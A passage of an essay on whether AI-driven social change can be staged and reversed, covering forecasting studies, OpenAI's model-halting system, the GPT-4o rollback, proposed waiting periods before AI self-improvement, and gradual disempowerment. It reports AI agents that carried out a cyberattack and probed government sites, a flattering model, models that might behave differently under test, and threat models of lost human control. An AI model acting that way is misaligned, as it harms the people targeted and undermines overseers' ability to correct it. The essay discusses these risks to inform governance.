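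But someone has to write the questions, and Collingridge was worried about outcomes that no one had thought of. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) addresses part of this problem by training models on open-ended questions, and suggests that future systems may come up with possibilities that people miss. It also says that social systems are predictable only up to a limit, and that no one yet knows where that limit is. An AI that could come up with such possibilities might have asked in 1921 what lead would do in exhaust fumes, but a chemistry professor asked almost the same thing in 1922 and it made little difference.

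A staged transformation needs forecasts of how people will react to a change, and language models can accurately predict the results of some experiments on such reactions. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. They showed GPT-4 the materials, had it answer as people of various backgrounds, and compared its average answers with the real ones. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, out of a maximum of 1. The correlation was no lower for unpublished experiments, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training. However, GPT-4 tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

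Other researchers simulate particular people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered a long social survey as each of them. The model's answers matched the person's own 69 percent of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81 percent of the time. But Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) later compared people with their simulated "digital twins" in 19 new studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between a person's answers and their twin's.

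Even an excellent simulation of this kind describes people as they are now. The survey experiments mostly measured what people said a few minutes after reading something, but the effects of a stage come from years of living in it. A model could predict how Dutch couples in 1960 would answer a question about the pill and still fail to predict their answers in 1975.

### Why hurricanes are easier

AI has greatly improved hurricane forecasts. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of about 165 nautical miles, compared with about 360 for the main American physics-based model, according to figures from the meteorologist Brian McNoldy. DeepMind trained its model on decades of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms.

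Those records are useful because a storm in 2025 obeys the same physical laws as one in 1985. Storms also don't respond to forecasts, whereas people may move house, change jobs or vote differently because of a prediction about their town. And there are no records of a way of life that no one has tried. Social forecasts are best when the change resembles an old one, as with Stockholm's congestion charge. The traffic model there came reasonably close to the actual result because planners had long experience of how drivers respond to costs. They had no comparable record for predicting how attitudes to the charge would change.

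### Rehearsing a technology that does not exist

Another approach is to test how people behave in a simulated future. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose this in *The Science Fiction Science Method* as a direct response to Collingridge. They see two ways out of his dilemma, keeping regulation flexible and predicting a technology's effects as early as possible, and they develop the second. Researchers randomly assign present-day participants to different versions of an immersive simulation, then measure what they do as well as what they say. For instance, a team in 2000 might have built a mock social network and found that users compared themselves with more successful people, or became angrier when the network rewarded outrage.

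The main example Rahwan and colleagues give is their work on driverless cars. From 2016 they asked people whom a car should save in an unavoidable crash. Participants generally thought, as citizens, that cars should save as many lives as possible, but as consumers they preferred a car that protected its passengers. A later online experiment, the Moral Machine, collected over 40 million decisions from around the world, and other researchers used virtual reality to put participants inside such a crash. Rahwan and colleagues say this work has informed policy recommendations and legislation.

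Rahwan and colleagues quote a remark that a good science-fiction story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". They acknowledge that driverless cars could change how cities use land and how people commute, and that these effects are difficult to study behaviourally. The driverless-car experiments instead studied how consumers would react to different designs and rules, which was easier. Land use and commuting are what made the petrol car so hard to change, so the method is weakest on the effects that matter most for entrenchment.

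Science-fiction experiments also have an unusual validity problem, because the world their findings are supposed to apply to does not exist yet and may never exist. Participants may behave differently from real users, because people are bad at predicting their own feelings even in familiar situations. And an afternoon in a simulator is too short for them to get used to a change.

But some results can be checked later. About a decade ago, experiments found that people cooperated less with machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. This was speculative at the time, but software agents now negotiate and handle complaints for companies, so researchers can see whether people treat them the same way. If researchers recorded how well many such experiments matched later behavior, planners would learn which kinds of rehearsal to trust.

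A simulation of a stage wouldn't have to be very reliable to be useful. In Gans's model of AI adoption, with a 45 percent chance of harm, research that caught more than 57 percent of harms and raised no false alarms was better than entering a reversible stage to find out. A simulation that caught 80 percent of harms would still be better if it raised false alarms about fewer than 38 percent of harmless changes. But it is hard to know whether simulations catch 80 percent or 20 percent of the harms from a way of life that no one has lived.

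### Switching back

AI can make some old decisions much easier to reverse. Companies often keep obsolete software because rewriting it would take years and the people who understood it have left. In 2025 Airbnb reported using language models to convert nearly 3,500 test files from one programming tool to another. Its engineers had estimated that the work would take a year and a half by hand, but they finished in six weeks. The models had converted three-quarters of the files after four hours and 97 percent after four days, and engineers completed the rest.

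Such savings could make a stage worth entering. In Gans's model, again with a 45 percent chance of harm, entering a stage loses 0.058 on average if going back costs half of one stage's benefit. If AI halves the cost of going back, entering gains 0.044. But the same tools make it cheaper to abandon the old system, so a government might scrap it sooner. The savings also apply mainly to software. The school district with the AI tutors could have converted its records in a weekend, but it would still have needed buildings and teachers, and the teachers had already found other work.

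AI companies can also discover some harms quickly because so many people use their products. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. Users noticed at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. A company that measures only satisfaction can miss the harm of flattery, because people may enjoy being flattered.

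Stopping a model inside a laboratory is faster still. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models stop. Stopping was also the default in Stockholm's trial.

OpenAI had recent reasons to build it. The company suspended part of its training in August 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported a second pause within three months, in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates that pause from 20 September to 1 October. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and applies separate safeguards to research, internal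 use and public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop a model, so they exclude the time it takes to notice the problem and make that decision. The system also can't undo anything a model has already done to computers elsewhere. OpenAI was able to pause for eleven days because few people outside the company relied on the models in training. Withdrawing a model is much harder once the public depends on it.

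### What AI makes harder to undo

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it loses that ability once it publishes the model's weights. These are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already made copies. For published weights, lock-in may take only a few hours, and it happens before anyone has gathered evidence from public use.

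Publishing a model's weights prevents society from returning to a time when no one had the model, but it can make it easier for people to go back to that model after trying a newer one. If a hospital finds that a new model is worse than the old one, it can switch back only if someone still runs the old one. With the old model's weights on its own computers, the hospital can run it without the developer's permission.

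People can also lose skill while they use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

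The drop may not be entirely due to lost skill. The study did not randomly assign exposure to AI, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced, which suggests that the workload or the patients had changed too. But if even part of the drop came from lost skill, doctors at a hospital that turned off the AI would not immediately perform as well as they had before. The hospital could guard against this by having every doctor work without AI on some days, which would also reveal a decline early.

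OpenAI's attempts to retire GPT-4o met a different obstacle, opposition from users. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and within about a day OpenAI promised to restore it for paying customers. It finally removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite further protests and petitions. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

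Turning GPT-4o off was technically easy, but it took OpenAI six months and two attempts. The users who objected most were the most attached to the model. Their attachment is hard to interpret because some of what they valued may have been the same eagerness to please that plaintiffs in 2025 lawsuits blamed for encouraging suicide and delusions in other users. If a stage of change gave people AI companions, its planners would have to expect similar protests when withdrawing them, even if the companions were doing harm. OpenAI eventually succeeded, probably because it offered a substitute and gave most users time to move to it.

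### Is there time to learn?

Whether people can learn from each stage also depends on how fast AI changes society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic and social effects will take decades. They distinguish invention, which produces new AI methods, from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and adoption, which puts the products to use, each with its own speed limit. A better model has little effect on a hospital until someone builds a product around it and the hospital reorganises its work. Such delays also slowed earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity.

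If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have time to notice problems and respond. They recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and make society resilient. They present their forecast as a median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it. Capabilities have advanced enormously since they wrote, but adoption has been slower. In December 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects rapid progress, acknowledged that AI had not yet automated white-collar jobs from end to end, as far as the data showed. He thought this might begin within a year or two (Patel 2026, *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*).

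Slow adoption doesn't guarantee that evidence will arrive in time. Leaded petrol took years to spread, and officials still recognised its harm decades too late. The extra time helps only if someone is looking for the harm and has no reason to hide it.

The argument that AI could make the transition much faster starts with its effect on research. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and argued that its capabilities were advancing too fast for work on its risks to keep up. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the evaluation group METR found in November 2026 that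 Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it.

Faster research would not shorten the forty years that mesothelioma takes to appear, or the time that children take to grow up. At ten times the usual pace of change, forty years would contain four centuries' worth of new technology, so society would be many stages further on by the time evidence about one stage arrived.

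The two views disagree least about AI companies. A hospital or school may take years to reorganise around a new model, but the model's developer can use it to build a better one as soon as training ends. Slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection from this process, known as recursive self-improvement.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed slowing that process with a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model with significantly greater capabilities could be used to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

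Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which freed staff to work on security. They found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

If lock-in begins when the new model starts work on its successor, a problem that takes 45 days to appear and 30 days to act on could be dealt with during a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the company would have to find the problem and decide what to do about it in two weeks. That would have been enough time for the flattering version of GPT-4o, but many harms would take more than 90 days to find and act on.

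| Possible harm | What would reveal it | Could it show within 90 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery or erratic behaviour | Heavy use by many people | Yes, if the model is in wide use |
| Breaking into outside systems | Monitoring and security tests | Often, if the model doesn't behave differently under test |
| Loss of professional skill | Unaided performance before and after | Perhaps, if someone measures it from the start |
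| Fewer jobs for new graduates | Several rounds of hiring | No |
| Worse learning by children | Years of school results | No |
| A flaw passed on to the next model | Study of the next model | No, because that model doesn't exist yet |

Loss of skill is a borderline case. The Polish study compared three-month periods, so the drop it measured in unaided detection rates had appeared within about 90 days. But the examinations took place in 2021 and 2022, and the results came out in August 2025. Analysing and publishing the data took up most of the time before the evidence was available. A hospital that tracked unaided detection rates every month could have seen the drop years earlier.

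Patel would add to the waiting period the condition that no model could help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. He argues that a company unable to stop its model from helping someone make a bioweapon should not trust that model to build a more powerful one. He also fears that companies will otherwise keep their best models to themselves, since preparing a public release takes effort they could spend on using those models to build better ones.

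Public use would reveal more rare problems. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a company that runs 100,000 test conversations has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. Ten million conversations with the public should produce about ten cases. But harms that take years to develop would not appear sooner with more users, and some users would come to depend on the model during the test, as they did on GPT-4o. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, supports Patel's amendment but doubts that an uneventful release is strong evidence that a model is safe for self-improvement. A model helping a customer with a spreadsheet has few of the opportunities it would have while training its successor.

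The waiting period would also slow AI less than its length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated it using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In their simulation, a 60-day wait for each new AI model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The 126-day delay is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

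Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives similar figures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and he generously assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement. In his model, the six-week delay to Anthropic's training gains only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Lifland supports the waiting period and would make it longer. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

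The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that the company is six generations of models away from one it can't control. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days. Whether he is right depends on how dangerous the next few generations are, and we can't determine that from the three times. But if the harm he fears is real, lock-in would come when the company lost control, and evidence that arrived afterwards would be useless.

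Amodei designed the waiting period to keep self-improvement from getting out of control. Ninety days is also a useful amount of time to look for faults that heavy use or close monitoring can expose. For effects on work, children and skills, the wait would mainly let researchers collect a baseline. They could record how doctors perform without the new model and what pupils can do before they start learning with it, since no one will be able to take those measurements later.

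## Can stages that are each reversible add up to a change that is not?

A baseline is also useful because people tend to compare a new stage with the one just before it. A society could approve every stage by that comparison, always be able to undo the latest one, and still end up with a way of life it would have refused at the start and can no longer leave.

### Small decisions and drifting

The economist Alfred Kahn described how this can happen in a market in his 1966 essay *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. His example was the passenger railway in Ithaca, New York. The trains were the only way in or out of town that was reliable in all weathers, but in good weather travellers often went by car, bus or plane. Each choice was sensible and made no noticeable difference to the railway, but together the choices left it with too little revenue to cover its costs, and it closed.

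Kahn suggested asking residents how much they would pledge each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains available. Suppose 10,000 residents would each pledge $30 a year but spend only $20 on tickets, and the service costs $250,000 a year. The trains are worth $300,000 a year to the town, but the railway shuts down because it collects only $200,000. Residents chose how to make each trip but had no chance to choose whether to keep the railway.

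The ecologist William Odum found the same pattern in the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts. Hundreds of separate decisions about small plots destroyed almost half of the marshes between 1950 and 1970. No one had proposed this, and the public might well have voted to protect them.

People can transform their own lives in this way too. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in *Big Decisions* (2006) that decision theory works for middle-sized decisions but not for those that change who a person is. Someone who "opts" knows they are making such a decision and that it is hard to take back. Someone who "drifts" takes one small step after another and may recognise the transformation only in hindsight. For example, a woman who takes a one-year contract abroad and renews it nine times may never have decided to emigrate.

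The votes in a staged transformation are supposed to prevent drifting, but people vote only on the latest stage, not on the whole change. Suppose a society has three equal-sized groups, each rating its life at 5 out of 10. Everyone votes according to whether the latest stage made their own life better or worse.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | |
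| After stage 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | A and B |
| After stage 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | B and C |
| After stage 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | A and C |

All three stages pass by two to one, and everyone ends up worse off than at the start, even though no one misjudged anything or changed their standards.

### The rising cost of going back

Going back to the start may also become too expensive while each new stage still looks easy to undo. As an illustration, suppose it costs 1 to undo a stage and another 1 to undo each link between two stages. A link might be a school timetable from the first stage that employers used to set working hours in the second. If every stage is linked to every other, undoing *n* stages costs

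*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

| Stages in place | Cost of undoing the latest | Cost of undoing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |

Now suppose the first stage causes a harm of 8, and people can remove it only by undoing every later stage. If they find the harm by the third stage, going back means a loss of 6, which is worth accepting. If they find it at the fourth, the loss is 10, and they are better off living with the harm.

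Undoing the fourth stage alone costs only 4. If officials asked at each new stage whether a harm of 8 would justify reversing that stage, they would answer yes for the first seven. But after the third stage, the same harm would no longer justify going all the way back to the start.

Real links between stages are less regular than in this example. Some stages would hardly affect one another, while a single link, like a shared railway gauge, could cost more than all the rest. The example also leaves out any benefits of the later stages, which people would lose by going back. If it included them, lock-in would happen sooner.

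### Gradual disempowerment

Some stages affect people's ability to reverse any change. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state until people can't recover it, even if no AI plots to take power.

The argument is that large institutions serve people fairly well partly because they need people. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. An army needs soldiers who will obey, which limits what its commanders can order. Voters and customers also have influence, but part of it comes from the work they do. As AI replaces human work and judgement, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them. This loss of influence can also spread. For example, companies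 that no longer need workers could use their wealth to change the laws that protect workers.

Each step can look like a success. *Gradual disempowerment*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, describes a financial firm whose AI trades better than its human rivals and politicians who win elections with AI advisers. Their competitors then have to adopt AI too. Later, a company's share price might collapse when its board overrules its AI, or officials might no longer understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. By then the systems may be optimizing for measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people.

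Voters might approve AI in the tax office because refunds arrive sooner, then in the courts because cases finish sooner, then in the ministries that draft laws. Each stage could deliver what its planners promised, but after the third, a citizen who thought the tax system was unfair would have to appeal to an AI court and lobby an AI ministry. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds that organisations that save money by replacing people often lose the human skills they need to keep their systems governable.

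*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent when people have lost effective influence and have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Both conditions could hold while people kept the formal authority to reverse a stage. For example, a legal right to reverse it would be of little use if no one could run the courts without the AI.

There is some evidence that people like exchanges that may weaken their own judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or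 severe risk got higher ratings than average. Some users who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

The study comes mostly from Anthropic, and two of its four authors also worked on the disempowerment argument. It measured the potential for harm in single conversations, so it can't show whether institutions are becoming less responsive. The study also points out that losing a skill isn't always disempowering. Few people are worse off because they use GPS and can't navigate by the stars.

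### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson sets out the main objections in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue what its users want, or end with a few people holding most of the power. If AI replaced all human labour, wages would disappear, but the income would go to the humans who owned the machines. Governments could also tax any income AI systems earned. People with money would still decide which films and news services succeeded. Davidson also asks why political leaders and the heads of AI companies would let themselves lose power when truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

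Kulveit replied that ownership and taxation both depend on the state, so people would rely even more on a state that needed them less. A pensioner who loses his pension may be unable to earn a living, as a worker who lost her savings still could. Kulveit also doubted that people with formal power keep real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, though the king has little say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Another participant objected that English kings hadn't lost their power quietly, since Charles I fought a civil war over it and was beheaded. The example still supports Kulveit's claim that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that rulers fail to notice the loss.

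For a staged transformation, it matters less whether everyone loses power or only most people do. If a few owners and officials kept control, everyone else living through a stage would still need their consent to reverse it. Davidson accepts that such a concentration of power is a real danger, and that markets and culture could cause it without anyone trying to seize power.

He also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. A permanent change isn't necessarily bad. But people would need to be very sure the AI is aligned before giving up the means to correct it, and the stages were supposed to provide evidence of its alignment.

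Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that stories of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. New machinery has repeatedly provoked revolts, such as those of the Luddites in 1811–12 and the farm labourers of the Swing Riots in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. Countries with different laws would also adopt AI at different speeds, so a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

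Resistance of this kind could work like an unscheduled vote to go back. But Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the early revolts were often short-lived, and the power looms stayed. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI to band together to defend it. Their number would grow with each stage, so protest might be most likely to succeed early on, when people have less reason to protest.

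### Can people respond as problems appear?

Davidson's objection that matters most for a staged transformation is that gradual problems give people time. He argues that people will understand the risks much better once they start to appear, and can use powerful AI to deal with them. The case for making changes in stages relies on the same reasoning.

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes when people can lose the ability to reverse a gradual change. Its example is a city that gradually falls under the control of organised crime. The gang intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, so each success makes the next one harder to prevent. A threat can weaken people's ability to understand a problem, act on it, or work together. The point of no return typically comes well before the worst harm, when people still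 have considerable power but no longer enough to reverse the change.

Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt admit that they have no tight argument that most catastrophes follow this pattern. Whether Davidson is right depends on what the early stages damage. If AI makes hospitals more expensive, journalists, courts and voters can still respond, but if it replaces the journalists and the courts, people may notice the problem later and take longer to act, while going back keeps getting harder. Stages that affect people's ability to find and correct mistakes should therefore come last, even if they offer large benefits.

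### Keeping the way back open

Comparing each stage with the starting point, as well as with the previous stage, would reveal small losses that add up. Suppose every stage cuts the time people spend with their neighbours by 3 percent. A survey could easily miss a drop of that size, but after ten stages the total drop is 26 percent. In the example of the three groups, everyone would vote to return from stage 3 to the starting point if going back took no money or effort.

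For this comparison, researchers must decide before the first stage what to record, and they must run regular surveys. To detect disempowerment, they might record how often officials overrule an AI system and whether those officials could run the service without it. The comparison fails if it is made after reversal is no longer worthwhile, or if voters no longer remember the starting point. It also doesn't show which stage did the damage.

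Planners could also space the stages according to the slowest harm they are worried about. In the illustration, people have to find a harm from the first stage before the fourth begins, three gaps later. A harm that takes 18 months to appear would need gaps of at least six months. One that takes 20 years, such as the effect of a new kind of schooling on pupils once they are adults, would need gaps of nearly seven years. For a cancer that takes 40 years, the gaps would be a little over 13 years, and the fifth stage would begin about 53 years after the first.

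If the stages turned out to be good, many people would die waiting for the benefits. Even with a long gap, habits, jobs and investments could make the first stage hard to undo before the second began. Planners could also miss a harm that takes longer than the gap to appear. Competition makes waiting harder still. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that limiting the use of AI would be much harder to coordinate than pausing its development, because so many companies and countries would gain by using it. A country that waited seven years between stages might see its rivals go through all five in that time.

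Planners can move faster if they limit the links between stages. If six stages are all linked, undoing them costs 21. If planners divide them into two separate groups of three, say one for schools and one for housing, undoing either group costs 6, so a harm worth 8 would still be worth removing. Separation requires duplication, though, and some reforms work only in combination. It also fails if the stages share something that planners overlooked. Schools, courts and hospitals that all rely on the same AI model are linked through it, even if they have separate budgets and staff. Kulveit and colleagues worry about such links between the economy, culture and the state, which no planner would have designed or could easily cut.

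Finally, a society could leave some towns or institutions as they were. They would preserve the skills needed to go back, and would let people compare life with and without the stages at the same time, which a record of the starting point can't do. Differences between countries might provide some of these benefits for free. But a few towns could not quickly supply a whole country with teachers or judges, and they would lose residents if life elsewhere seemed better. Like Ithaca's railway, they would have many people glad to have them available and few choosing to use them. Everyone else would have to pay to maintain them every year, even when no one wanted to go back.
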